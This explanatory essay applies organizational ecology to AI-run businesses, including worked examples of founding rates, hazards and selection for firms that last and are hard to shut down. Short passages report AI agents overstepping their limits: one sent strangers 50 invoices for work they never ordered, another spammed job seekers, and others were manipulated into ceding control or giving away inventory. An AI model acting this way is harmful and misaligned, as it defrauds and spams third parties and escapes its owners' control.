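# Organizational Ecology and Selection for Self-Perpetuating AI-Run Organizations

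## What organizational ecology is and what is being asked about AI-run organizations

Organizational ecology is a branch of sociology that studies organizations much as demographers study human populations. Its researchers track how many organizations start, how many close and how long they last, and use this data to explain why the organizations of one decade differ from those of the decade before. The field dates from a 1977 paper by Michael Hannan and John Freeman, *The Population Ecology of Organizations*.

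The same method applies to firms that AI systems run. Suppose several hundred such firms compete in one line of business. Some lose money and close. Owners copy others, including their software, under a new name. Ten years later, the firms still in business differ from the original ones. They might hold more cash, tie customers into longer contracts, or be harder for an owner to shut down. The question is whether this kind of competition would fill the economy with organizations that preserve and enlarge themselves, without any designer or agent intending it.

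An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, regardless of who owns it or is legally responsible for it. A few already exist. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini model, runs a café for the AI safety startup Andon Labs. It placed job advertisements, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers while human staff did the catering, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. The San Francisco startup Skyfall AI uses a network of agents to run three small digital businesses it bought, while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. Polsia, a platform whose agents run companies, raised $30 million at a valuation of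 $250 million with its founder as the only employee, according to Bloomberg Adria's *Jedan zaposleni, 250 miliona dolara i problem koji tek dolazi* (2026). These ventures are too few and too different to show what competition among AI-run firms would do, so studying that requires a theory of populations.

### Replacement and adaptation

Most writing on organizations before 1977 explained change by adaptation, in which managers notice a threat or an opening and adjust the organization to suit. Hannan and Freeman accepted that this happens but doubted that it explains most of the variety among organizations. They added a second explanation, selection, in which organizations of one kind close while organizations of another kind open or survive, so the population changes although few of its members do. George (2002), in an article for Stanford's business school, traces the idea to Hannan's puzzlement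 over why so many organizations fail if they are as easy to reshape as the management literature assumed.

George gives examples of replacement from airlines and steel. Pan Am, TWA and Eastern once dominated American air travel, and all three are gone. Bethlehem and U.S. Steel lost out to mini-mills such as Nucor. Steelmaking changed a great deal in those years, which ecologists attribute mainly to new companies displacing old ones, and much less to old ones learning new ways. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, describe the classical position that organizations, once founded, are under strong pressure to stay as they are (structural inertia), so populations change largely through foundings and closures.

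The 1977 paper did not establish this. It offered no empirical evidence for its theories (see AcaWiki's summary, *The population ecology of organizations*), and a list of failed airlines is an illustration chosen after the fact. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, still included adaptation versus selection among the field's six main debates.

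For AI-run firms, replacement is a hypothesis to test rather than assume, as an incident at Skyfall shows. Two of the company's agents got stuck passing a website update back and forth. Neither took responsibility for it, and one lacked the access to make the change. The network of agents then rewrote its own rules so that a coordinating agent steps in when others disagree. This was adaptation, because the same business continued with a different way of working. If AI-run firms do this often and easily, selection will explain less of how they change.

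Whether an event counts as adaptation or selection also depends on the unit chosen. If Skyfall had deleted the two agents and kept a third that worked better, that would have been selection among agents and adaptation by the business. Hannan and Freeman thought this difficulty manageable, because the two are no longer hard to tell apart once the unit is fixed. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) instead applies multi-level selection theory to firms that deploy AI agents, treating selection as operating on agents, teams, divisions and corporations at the same time. The unit here is the organization, because the worry about self-perpetuating firms concerns whole organizations.

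Organizational ecology borrows less from biology than its name suggests. Organizations have no genes, they learn, and a single organization can grow almost without limit, unlike an animal. Glenn Carroll, a student of Hannan's who became a leading figure in the field, told George that ecology served "as a source of inspiration" and not as a source for understanding organizations.

### A population of twenty firms

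Suppose twenty AI-run firms keep the books of online shops in one country. Each is an organization because it takes in resources (fees, computing time, customers' records) and provides a service under its own name. The firms share an organizational form, the blueprint that makes them the same kind of organization. Hannan and Freeman looked for such a blueprint in an organization's written rules, who actually does what, and the way of organizing that members and outsiders regard as proper.

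All organizations of one form that depend on the same resources make up a population. The bookkeeping firms qualify because they all need the same shops as customers. Haveman and David (2008) explain in *Ecologists and Institutionalists* that, in practice, researchers have grouped organizations with similar products, resources and identities. The boundary is an analytical tool and can change with the research question. Researchers studying competition for customers would group Mona's café with the other cafés in Stockholm. They would group it differently if they treated its AI manager as the defining part of the blueprint.

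A population's density is the number of organizations in it, so the bookkeeping population has a density of twenty in January. Ten of the firms, the reserve firms, keep enough money in the bank to cover a year's costs. The other ten, the payout firms, pay each month's profit to their owners. During the year five firms close and eight open. Six of the eight are copies: an owner duplicated the software, instructions and contracts of an existing firm, the parent, and registered a new company. The other two have no parent.

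| | Reserve firms | Payout firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive in January | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Closed during the year | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Founded as copies | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Founded without a parent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Alive in December | 11 | 12 | 23 |

The founding rate is the number of new organizations entering the population per unit of time, here eight a year. The mortality hazard is the chance that an organization still alive dies in the next unit of time. For the population as a whole it is 5 in 20, or 0.25 a year, but that average hides a hazard of 0.1 for reserve firms and 0.4 for payout firms. (All the closures in the table are of firms that were alive in January.)

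Selection is change in a population's make-up because members with some traits survive or are copied more than others. Survival and copying can pull in different directions, and fitness adds them up. An organization's fitness is its expected contribution to the next period's population, counting both its own survival and its copies. Writing *h* for the yearly hazard and *b* for the yearly number of copies per firm:

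fitness = (1 − *h*) + *b*

A reserve firm has a fitness of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, and a payout firm 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. If these rates held for ten years, every copy kept its parent's policy and no other firms entered, there would still be ten reserve firms, but the ten payout firms would have become about 26. The payout firms' share of the population would have risen from half to 72 percent without any firm changing its policy. All three assumptions are open to doubt. The second, that copies resemble their parents, is called heredity, and without it a difference in fitness this year has no lasting effect on the population. Numbers this small are also weak evidence, since luck alone could easily produce one closure among the reserve firms and four among the payout firms.

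### Lasting, growing and being copied

A self-perpetuating organization is one whose structure and behavior raise its chance of lasting, growing or being copied, whether or not anyone intends this. An organization can do one of these without another, as the bookkeeping firms show.

Reserve firms are the closest to the firms that never die that some people fear. At a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, they live ten years on average, compared with two and a half for payout firms. But payout firms take over the population because their owners have cash in hand to start new ones. An average payout firm leaves 1.25 copies over its lifetime, while an average reserve firm leaves one. A firm that hoards cash therefore lives longer but leaves fewer copies.

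That ranking can change. If a new registration fee cut the payout firms' copies from five a year to three, their fitness would drop to 0.9, and the reserve firms would grow in number relative to them without changing their own conduct.

Because firms can grow, size is a third measure. Suppose that in December the eleven reserve firms serve 60 shops each and the twelve payout firms serve 30 each. Payout firms are then the majority, but reserve firms hold 65 percent of the customers. Hannan and Freeman met the same problem with bureaucracy, which can spread through a society because one bureaucracy grows or because many small ones appear. They cited the economist Sidney Winter, who distinguished the survival of individual organizations from a form's market share. Fitness as defined above counts organizations, so it would miss a single AI-run firm that captured half the market. An assessment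 therefore has to report the size of firms as well as their number. Growth can also shorten a firm's life. A reserve firm that spends its reserve on a rival's customer list may double in size and end up as fragile as a payout firm.

The claim that "selection favors self-perpetuating firms" therefore can't be checked until we specify which of the three is meant and under what conditions of founding and closing it is supposed to hold.

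### An aim someone holds and a trait that is left over

Some organizations try to last or grow because a person or an AI system wants them to. Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, to be friendly and easygoing, and to work out the operating details by itself. Skyfall planned to buy a small business and double its revenue within six months. An organization can have an aim like these without achieving it, and an investigator can look for the aim in a prompt, a plan or a contract. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café was not yet profitable. It logged fewer than ten purchases most days, and on many days the fees for running the AI matched or exceeded the takings.

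A trait can also become common just because organizations without it have disappeared. Suppose some of the bookkeeping firms happened to start with a template for contracts that renew automatically, and others with a template for contracts that lapse after a year. After several bad years, most of the surviving firms have renewing contracts. The clause came with the template, and neither the owners nor the AI systems chose it in order to survive, but the population now consists mostly of firms that customers find hard to leave. This case is central to the worry, and an audit of each AI system's goals would not detect it, because the trait did not come from any system's goals.

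Actual cases are less clear. In April 2026, Andon Labs also opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI manager, which it still owns. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the company, and conceded that reporting the manager's decision to fire an employee served the company's interests. If publicity keeps the shop open, newsworthy decisions help it last even though the AI manager may have no interest in publicity. But the company may well want publicity, in which case the shop survives by its owner's design. Either way, one shop cannot show selection, which would require many such shops, with the less newsworthy ones closing.

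*How to Count AIs* (2026) expects selection among AI-run corporations to do some good. If the AI system controlling a corporation cannot judge which other AI systems are reliable and share its goals, the corporation may run out of assets and be unable to buy the computing power its models need. The surviving corporations would be coherent agents that a court could identify. The paper compares this process to the creative destruction that removes ordinary firms.

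The mechanism is plausible wherever no one covers the losses. By May the Stockholm café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, yet it was still open in November. A business with such figures can stay open only as long as someone is willing to fund it. Where insolvency does close firms, it removes those that run out of money, and the survivors may be good at bookkeeping or at keeping customers from leaving.

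### What would count as evidence

A snapshot of the population can't show how it came about. The December totals in the table, eleven reserve firms and twelve payout firms, could also have arisen without any closures, if one reserve firm had switched policy and then two reserve firms and one payout firm had opened. The first history is mostly selection, while this one is adaptation and entry. Only records that follow each firm from founding to closure can distinguish the two.

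Such records would support the worry if firms with a self-preserving trait closed less often, or left more copies, than otherwise similar firms; if the copies kept the trait; and if the share of firms with the trait rose by roughly as much as those differences predict. The trait must also do little for customers, since a firm that lasts because it keeps accurate books is no cause for alarm.

It would be evidence against unintended selection if the share of firms with the trait stayed flat while many firms opened and closed, or if owners closed firms with the trait as readily as firms without it. A rising share would also count against it if the share rose because owners wrote the trait into new firms or because existing firms adopted it. The result could still be harmful, but the remedy would then lie with the people who design and own the firms. A record of only three closures is too small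 to be evidence either way.

The first step is to decide which organizations count and record their births and deaths. The second is to estimate the founding rate and how size, growth and age each affect survival. The third is to find out whether firms adapt or are replaced, whether they meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection, who or what selects them, and whether selection favors profit or self-preservation. Firms that persist without performing well need separate study, as do the pressure to appear legitimate and the question of which existing organizations are displaced. High-frequency trading firms, whose software places orders faster than any person could, are a real population on which to test the method. The last step is to consider legal limits on how long organizations last and what they accumulate, based on the earlier findings.

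## Deciding which organizations count and recording their births and deaths

Ecologists build a dataset by defining an organizational form, going back to the first organizations that fit it, and following every entrant until it leaves. Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, describes this as the typical design for research on how populations evolve. A directory of firms in business today is much easier to get, but it omits the firms that died.

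### Starting with the first entrant

Carroll and Hannan applied the design to American car makers from 1885 to 1981. They found 2,149 producers and more than 3,000 organized but unsuccessful attempts to make cars. Most of the previously unknown firms were small, and some critics thought such firms were too unimportant to include.

Carroll answered that a rule dropping every firm that made fewer than ten cars a year would exclude Buick, Olds, Packard, Marmon and U.S. Motor, because their early operations were tiny. The Williamson Motor Car Company of 1907 would have to stay in, although it never produced a car, because its $100,000 in capital made it a serious potential competitor. To write a rule that keeps the future giants, a researcher must already know which firms succeeded. The resulting dataset has survivor bias, because it includes the small firms that grew but omits the many that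 started the same way and died.

A related fault, left truncation, arises when records begin later than the population did, so firms that died early never appear. Suppose 100 firms open in the same month. Half are fragile, with a hazard of 0.5 a year, and half are sturdy, with a hazard of 0.1. Thirty die in the first year, a hazard of 0.30. An investigator who arrives after three years finds about 43 firms, 36 of them sturdy. The hazard measured over the next year is 0.16, roughly half the starting figure, though no firm has become safer. Statistical methods can allow for a late start by counting each firm's time at risk only from the day observation began, but they can't recover firms that nobody recorded.

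Researchers must separately decide how broadly to define the population. Carroll and Anand Swaminathan studied American brewing from 1975 to 1990 and identified 200 breweries operating in late 1989: 25 mass producers, 71 microbreweries and 104 brewpubs. The economist Victor Tremblay objected that the small brewers did not belong in the same market, since a 5 percent rise in the price of Budweiser would lead few of its drinkers to switch to ales that cost twice as much. Carroll replied that all three kinds used the same ingredients and roughly the same techniques, and that people bought their beer for the same purposes. The small brewers were therefore potential competitors, and a study that excluded them until they became important would miss how that happened.

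By the same reasoning, the AI-run bookkeeping firms in the earlier example belong in the same dataset as bookkeeping firms run by people, and the investigator should count the two forms separately even while the AI-run share is tiny. The weakness of this design is that findings about one population, such as bookkeeping firms, may not apply to others, such as cafés. Carroll would address this by studying many populations.

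### Who decides, who owns, who signs and who can switch it off

Of these four questions, only the question of who decides determines whether a firm is AI-run, and it is harder to answer than it looks. At Skyfall, every action proposed by Steve, the company's network of agents, passes through a policy engine that applies the owner's rules and others learned over time. According to Skyfall AI, the engine can let the action run, let it run and notify the owner, ask for approval, or block it. For instance, an owner could allow refunds of up to $30 and hold back larger ones.

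Records like these can be used to calculate the share of decisions that went ahead without approval. It is better to sort decisions by type (pricing, purchasing, hiring, marketing, choice of product), because in a raw count a thousand small refunds would outweigh one decision to double prices. A firm can then be classed as AI-run if the AI system has the final say in most of these types. Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, Andon Market, qualifies on this measure. The trade site blooloop reported that the shop's AI manager, Luna, chose the products, prices, opening hours, decor and staff.

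The advertised owner of an AI-run business may not be the party that signs its contracts. Andon Market's website advertises "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and carries a motto signed "Luna, Owner", but Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs signed the three-year lease and legally employs the two full-time workers. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) describes a similar division planned by Skyfall, in which people would sign the acquisition papers, set up the banking and file the taxes. An investigator who looked for AI-run firms in a company register might therefore find only the parent companies.

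Whether someone can switch a firm off directly affects its hazard of death. In Project Vend, Anthropic's experiment with an AI shopkeeper called Claudius, staff persuaded Claudius that they had elected a colleague chief executive of the shop, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Without overseers, the same shop might have kept running under the impostor. The dataset should record who can stop each firm and whether they have ever done so.

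### The AI-run businesses of 2025 and 2026

Skyfall has the best commercial results. By November 9, 2026, Steve-001 had been running two acquired businesses for over two months and a third for a week. Skyfall reported that monthly revenue at the first had grown 2.3 times over the last quarter, and that revenue at the second had stabilized after five years of decline. Stanciuc put the second's revenue 3 percent below its level at purchase. The quarter may include some weeks before Steve-001 took over, so Steve-001 may not be responsible for all the growth.

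Skyfall relied on a great deal of human work besides the owner's rules and approvals, since the founders of its three businesses had built the products and won the first customers. The sample also has survivorship bias, because Skyfall could buy only businesses that had lasted long enough to be for sale. The company has set aside $2 million to buy five more, which will have the same bias.

Agents that started from nothing did much worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents, each built on a different model, received $300, a computer, a bank account, a payment account and an email address. They were told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Their combined cash fell from $2,100 to $1,740.20, and they earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. Running the models cost about another $2,800, which did not come out of the agents' balances.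 One agent, Quinn, sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Another collected addresses from a hiring forum and spammed job seekers. The lab's staff halted both agents' runs and voided the invoices.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes the lab's earlier trial, in which starting with an existing business did not help much. An agent called Saul took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours. Users rose from 61 to 66, but cash fell from $350 to $250.50 and there was no new revenue.

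Project Vend has run for longer and has improved. The shop opened in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025 with a refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet, and it lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that by December, newer models and better tools had largely eliminated loss-making weeks, and Claudius had opened in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. People still stocked the shelves, made deliveries, approved purchases and got Claudius out of bad deals. The customers were mostly Anthropic's own employees, some of whom were trying to trick it.

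Andon Labs, which supplied the hardware and software for Project Vend, now itself runs Andon Market and the Stockholm café. Andon Market started with a $100,000 budget, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the store was losing money fast by September.

The newest results, from December 5, come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each founded five online businesses and competed for profit. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Andon Labs supplied $1,000 per business, a bank account, a debit card, payment processing and web hosting, and allowed no human help after that. It also banned unsolicited messages, which some of Bottleneck's agents had used as their main sales method.

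All fifteen businesses lost money in the 77 hours. Claude's five made eleven sales and lost $203 each on average, Gemini's made one sale and lost $256, and GPT-6.2 Astra's made none and lost only $89, which put Astra in first place. Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, and Andon Labs attributed this more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Results in simulations are much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra ended a simulated year of running a vending machine with $15,515 on average. Simulated firms don't belong in the population because they face no real suppliers or creditors.

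Carroll's warning about size rules also applies to AI-run businesses. A researcher who counted only those with at least one paying customer would leave out all seven of Bottleneck's businesses and ten of Andon's fifteen new ones, including all five of Astra's. The remaining five would all belong to Claude or Gemini, and the researcher would have no record of the most cautious strategy, which lost the least money.

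There are roughly thirty of these businesses, and 22 of them have a record of about three days, which is far too short to estimate how long such firms live. Researchers estimate a hazard by dividing the number of deaths by the total time they observed the firms, and fifteen firms watched for 77 hours add up to only 48 firm-days. Even if none of them had closed, the data would be compatible with a hazard of 6 percent a day (at the 95 percent confidence level), and at that rate half the firms would be gone in eleven days.

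### Births and deaths of firms that can be copied

A workable rule is that an organization is born on the day it first has its own money to spend, has something to offer customers, and makes its decisions separately from any other organization. It dies on the day it permanently loses any of these. A copy of a firm's software doesn't count as a new firm until it meets all three conditions. Projects that have money but never offer anything to customers resemble the failed attempts at car making that Carroll studied, and they should be listed separately.

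Under this rule, a fork, or duplicate of a running firm, counts as a birth only when it begins to trade on its own account. Claudius's shops in New York and London look more like branches, which count as growth, because Anthropic added their profits to San Francisco's. The machine Anthropic placed in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom is closer to a separate firm. Reporters controlled it and talked it into giving away its entire inventory, and it went bankrupt without bankrupting the office shops.

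A firm that is sold carries on under a new owner, so a sale alone is not a death. If the buyer replaces the AI system with human managers, the firm survives but leaves the AI-run population, and the investigator should record a different kind of exit. Skyfall's businesses went from human to AI management. Their age is counted from their founding, but their time at risk as AI-run firms starts on the day Steve took over. Listing them as founded in 2026 would make firms that had already survived for several years look like unusually successful newcomers.

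In a merger, if one firm's decision system goes on to run the combined business, that firm survives and the other ends by absorption. If a new system replaces both, two firms have ended and one has begun. Absorption needs a separate code from bankruptcy because buyers often want firms that are doing well, and an analysis that combined the two could make success appear to increase a firm's risk of failure.

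Researchers need to set in advance how long an organization can be dormant before it counts as dead. One of Bottleneck's agents chose to sleep for more than 40 of its 72 hours, but its business was still alive. For ordinary trading firms, the cutoff might be 90 days without a transaction, with the death dated to the last transaction. If a firm is still alive when an experiment ends, its record is what statisticians call censored and should not be counted as a death.

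When an owner restores a firm from a backup, the firm's obligations are a better guide to whether it is the same firm than its software, which may be identical either way. If the restored firm keeps its bank account, contracts and debts, it has been through an interruption. If it starts again with new accounts and no obligations to the old customers, the old firm has died and its copy has been born. A shared name is weak evidence that two firms are the same. Bottleneck called its GPT 5.6 Sol agent Saul in both trials, but the first Saul ran an app, while the second had different money and offered to repair other companies' web pages.

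The dates should come from bank statements, contracts and server logs, because an AI manager's memory is unreliable. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. Mona, the café's manager, similarly lost track of past orders, a member of Andon's staff told the Associated Press (quoted by Landymore).

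One owner may run a hundred variants. They count as a hundred organizations if each has its own account and makes its own decisions, but as a single firm running a hundred experiments if they share an account and a customer list. Even when they are separate organizations, they are not independent evidence. If the owner closes ninety of them at once, the dataset gains ninety deaths from one decision, and any trait those ninety happened to share will look like a cause of death. Each entry should therefore list the owner, the parent, the underlying model and the launch date, so that the analysis can group firms whose survival is linked.

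### Counting a relaunch as a death

How a study treats relaunches can reverse its finding. In the earlier example of ten reserve firms and ten payout firms that keep books for online shops, five firms closed for good during the year. Suppose that six others shut down after a software fault, relaunched from a backup a month later, and were trading in December. Five of those six were reserve firms, which had the cash to pay for a restart.

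| | Reserve firms | Payout firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive in January | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Closed for good | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Shut down, then relaunched | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hazard if a relaunch is an interruption | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Hazard if the shutdown is a death | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Payout firms are four times as likely to die as reserve firms if a shutdown followed by a relaunch is treated as an interruption. If every shutdown counts as a death, reserve firms appear more fragile, because their cash reserves help them relaunch and the same firm can then be counted as dying several times.

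The second count also raises the founding rate from eight a year to fourteen, because the six relaunched firms count as new entrants. If the investigator lists each relaunched firm as a copy of its predecessor, fitness stays at 1.0 for reserve firms and 1.1 for payout firms, because every extra death comes with an extra copy. If the investigator lists them as new firms without parents, fitness falls to 0.5 for reserve firms and 1.0 for payout firms. The reserve policy then appears to be dying out, even though the number of reserve firms has risen from ten to eleven.

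Owners may also have reasons to obscure the record. An owner might close a firm to escape refunds, then reopen it a few days later under another name with the same software. Under the rule above, the reopened firm is a new organization, and the customers have lost their claims. A dataset that doesn't link the copy to its parent would show an ordinary failure followed by an unrelated founding.

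## Estimating founding rates when a new firm costs almost nothing

Organizational ecologists have found that the founding rate depends on how many organizations of the same form already exist, a relationship they call density dependence. This finding gives them reason to doubt that the number of firms would soar if starting one cost almost nothing. Carroll considers density dependence the subject of the field's most successful research program.

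### Familiarity and crowding

The first firms of a new form struggle to get started because investors are wary, customers and suppliers don't understand the business, and workers with the right skills are hard to find. These obstacles shrink as more firms open and people come to take the form for granted. Legitimacy here means this familiarity, which is separate from legal approval. Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, add that the know-how for building an organization often exists only inside organizations of the same kind, which therefore train future founders. Each additional firm helps less as the form becomes familiar, so the tenth firm adds more legitimacy than the five-hundredth.

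Crowding, by contrast, discourages founders and investors and makes it harder for existing firms to stay in business. Firms of one form compete for the same customers, staff and money, and the number of possible rivalries grows much faster than the number of firms. Ten firms make 45 possible pairs of rivals, and a hundred make 4,950.

Two formulas express this, with *N* standing for density:

founding rate = a·N^α·exp(−γN²)

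mortality hazard = b·N^(−α)·exp(γN²)

The founding rate applies to the whole population, and the hazard applies to each firm. In general terms, the constant *a* reflects how easy founding is, including its cost, and *b* reflects how dangerous the business is. (This *b* is unrelated to the copies per firm in the fitness formula.) The term N^α represents familiarity. When α is between 0 and 1, each added firm raises the founding rate by less than the one before.

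The term exp(−γN²) represents crowding, where exp(*x*) means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Because γ is tiny, this term stays close to 1 while there are few firms and then drops steeply as their number grows. The hazard has the same two terms with the signs of their exponents reversed, so familiarity lowers it and crowding raises it. As density increases, the founding rate rises and then falls, and the hazard does the opposite.

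### Unions, brewers and car makers

Hannan and Freeman tested the founding formula on American labor unions. They compiled the histories of 633 national unions and analyzed the 479 that groups of workers founded between 1836 and 1985, leaving out those created by mergers and splits. Their estimates of α ranged from 0.40 to 0.55, and those of γ from 0.000021 to 0.000030. The founding rate was highest when there were about 100 unions, roughly double the rate at 10 unions. In 1954, when the number of unions reached its maximum of 211, the founding rate had fallen back to about its level at 20 unions.

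The pattern held when Hannan and Freeman allowed for wages, business failures, national income and other economic conditions. They also found that more foundings in one year raised the founding rate the next year, up to roughly 15 foundings. Above that number, additional foundings lowered the rate. One explanation is that founders take new organizations as a sign of opportunity until the market looks saturated.

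*Relationship between legitimation, competition and organizational death* (Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes, 2004) reviewed 71 tests of the model on mortality and found that only eight significantly contradicted it. About a dozen more went against it without reaching statistical significance. American breweries from 1633 to 1988 fit the predicted pattern, though local breweries studied separately did not. British, French and American car makers fit it, but German car makers significantly contradicted it. The tally somewhat overstates the support because many tests reuse the same populations, with American labor unions appearing five times.

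Carroll attributes most of the contrary results to records that start too late and miss the years when a form is becoming familiar. That can't explain the result for German car makers, whose records start in 1885 like those of the other three countries. The model also fits the later history of many industries poorly. In the model, a population climbs to a ceiling and stays there, but the number of American car makers fell from almost 350 around 1910 to fewer than 50 in 1945. A ceiling calculated from the formulas is therefore a poor forecast of how many firms will exist decades later. Carroll lists these later declines as an unsolved problem.

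Crowding at the time of founding can also harm a firm for the rest of its life. Of the 34 tests that Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes list, 32 found higher mortality among organizations founded when density was high. The two exceptions were American trade associations and Pennsylvania telephone companies, where organizations that survived a harsh start seemed less likely to fail afterwards. Anand Swaminathan's 1996 study of American breweries and Argentine newspapers found that scarce resources at founding raised mortality only in the early years, while a poor position in a tightly packed market raised it permanently. Better software might help an AI-run firm recover from a lack of early resources, but it would not win back customers who had already signed with rivals.

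### Familiarity that nobody measured

Some sociologists object that these studies never measured familiarity. Researchers counted organizations, found the predicted curve and inferred that acceptance had caused the early part of it. But the early deaths of fragile firms could also cause it, by lowering the average risk of failure as a population grows, even if nobody has become more accepting of the form.

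Carroll replied that directly measuring what people took for granted decades or centuries ago might delay the research for a long time. Until someone finds a way to do it, he thought it sensible to infer familiarity from a formal model. This defense is fair for research on nineteenth-century unions but much weaker for AI-run firms, because researchers can question the firms' bankers, suppliers and customers. They could record each year what share of banks will open an account for an AI-run firm, and check whether foundings follow that share or only the number of firms.

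*Organizational Form Emergence*, a 2014 meta-analysis, found that the familiarity effect was positive on average but differed greatly in size between populations. It tended to be stronger in manufacturing and in for-profit industries, which the study linked to simple goals and tangible products. AI-run online businesses have a simple goal, profit, but many sell services rather than tangible products. The estimates for unions are therefore only a rough guide to how quickly such businesses would become familiar.

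### Making founding a hundred times easier

Take α = 0.5 and γ = 0.000025, which are within the range of the union estimates for foundings, and assume that the same values apply to mortality. The founding rate peaks where N = √(α/2γ), which is 100. The population stops growing when foundings equal deaths, or when the founding rate equals the hazard multiplied by the number of firms:

a·N^0.5·exp(−γN²) = N·b·N^(−0.5)·exp(γN²)

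With α at exactly 0.5 the powers of *N* cancel, which leaves a/b = exp(2γN²), or N = √(ln(a/b)/2γ).

If a/b is 10, the population settles at about 215 firms. If AI then makes founding so much easier that *a* rises a hundredfold while *b* stays the same, a/b becomes 1,000, but the population grows by only 73 percent, to about 372. Each firm's hazard rises about 7.6 times, because most of the extra foundings replace firms that failed because of crowding. The table converts these results to years by initially setting *b* at 0.5 a year, and adds two variations.

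| | Firms | Foundings a year | Hazard a year | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 215 | 23 | 0.11 | 9.3 years |
| Founding 100 times easier | 372 | 305 | 0.82 | 15 months |
| Founding 100 times easier, and founders ignore crowding | 526 | about 11,500 | 21.8 | 17 days |
| Survival 100 times easier, founding unchanged | 372 | 3 | 0.008 | 122 years |

(The hazards are continuous rates. At 0.82 a year, about 56 percent of firms close within a year.)

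The result depends heavily on which constant changes. If AI made firms better at surviving and left founding as it was, *b* would fall a hundredfold and the population would again settle at 372, but each firm's hazard would drop to about a thirteenth of its starting level. Counting firms would not distinguish this population of long-lived firms from one in which firms last 15 months. AI could plausibly affect both founding and survival, since the same software that makes a firm cheap to copy may make it cheap to keep open.

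The example also assumes that crowding discourages founders as much as before. Someone risking their savings will hesitate to open the three-hundredth bookkeeping firm in a small country, but an owner whose software can launch firms for a few cents may not. If founders ignored crowding altogether, failures would rise by nearly as much as foundings, and the average firm would last 17 days.

The model also assumes that the crowding constant γ stays fixed, that all firms are alike, and that conditions stay stable long enough for the population to settle. It leaves out firm size. The number of American unions leveled off about 40 years before their membership began to grow explosively, so a ceiling on the number of AI-run firms would not limit how large they become.

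By raising turnover, cheap founding speeds up selection, but only where new firms inherit the traits of existing ones. Suppose a tenth of firms have a trait that reduces their hazard by 10 percent, both kinds of firm are copied equally often, and every copy keeps its parent's trait. The trait would take about 200 years to reach half the population at the starting hazard of 0.11, and about 27 years at 0.82. But if new firms were not copies, and a tenth of them had the trait whatever the existing firms were like, its share would settle at only 11 percent.

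### Registrations and operating firms

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* reports 501,609 applications to start businesses in the United States in October 2026. Since January 2025, monthly applications have averaged about 70 percent more than in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic, according to Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*. Duprey considers AI the most likely reason for the increase, because it can produce first drafts of the websites, advertising and bookkeeping that founders used to pay other people for.

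That explanation is plausible, but Duprey cites no study that tests it and also points to workers who feel insecure and want a second income. Applications in January 2025 were 32 percent above the 2018–19 average, before any of the AI-run businesses described earlier had opened. AI-run firms did not contribute to that rise, though AI tools that help human founders may have.

Britain has had no comparable surge, although its founders can use the same tools. Incorporations fell by 10 percent in the year to March 2025 (Companies House, *Companies register activities April 2024 to March 2025*) and rose by only 1.67 percent the next year, to 815,277 (Ingham 2026, *UK company dissolutions reach 787,120 as Crown collects £129m*). This suggests that AI does not have a large effect everywhere, but the comparison is imperfect because other changes could also have discouraged new companies. Britain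 made identity checks compulsory for company directors in November 2025 and raised its registration fees in February 2026.

Neither country's figures measure how many operating firms are founded. As Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* (2026) explains, companies go on the register whether or not they ever trade. In the year to March 2026, Britain dissolved 97 companies for every 100 it registered. Companies that never traded may account for much of this turnover, even though it resembles the high turnover in the worked example.

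The dates of death are unreliable too. Ingham reports that the registrar struck off 46.9 percent of the companies dissolved between April and September 2026, typically because they had stopped filing accounts or the annual statement confirming their details. An AI agent could easily keep filing both for a company that no longer had any customers, so timely filings would be poor evidence that an AI-run firm was still in business.

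American statisticians distinguish paper companies from active businesses by looking for employees. The U.S. Census Bureau projects that 27,867 of October's applications, or 5.6 percent, will lead to businesses with a payroll within four quarters. This method works reasonably well for restaurants, but it would miss an AI-run bookkeeping firm with sixty customers and no staff.

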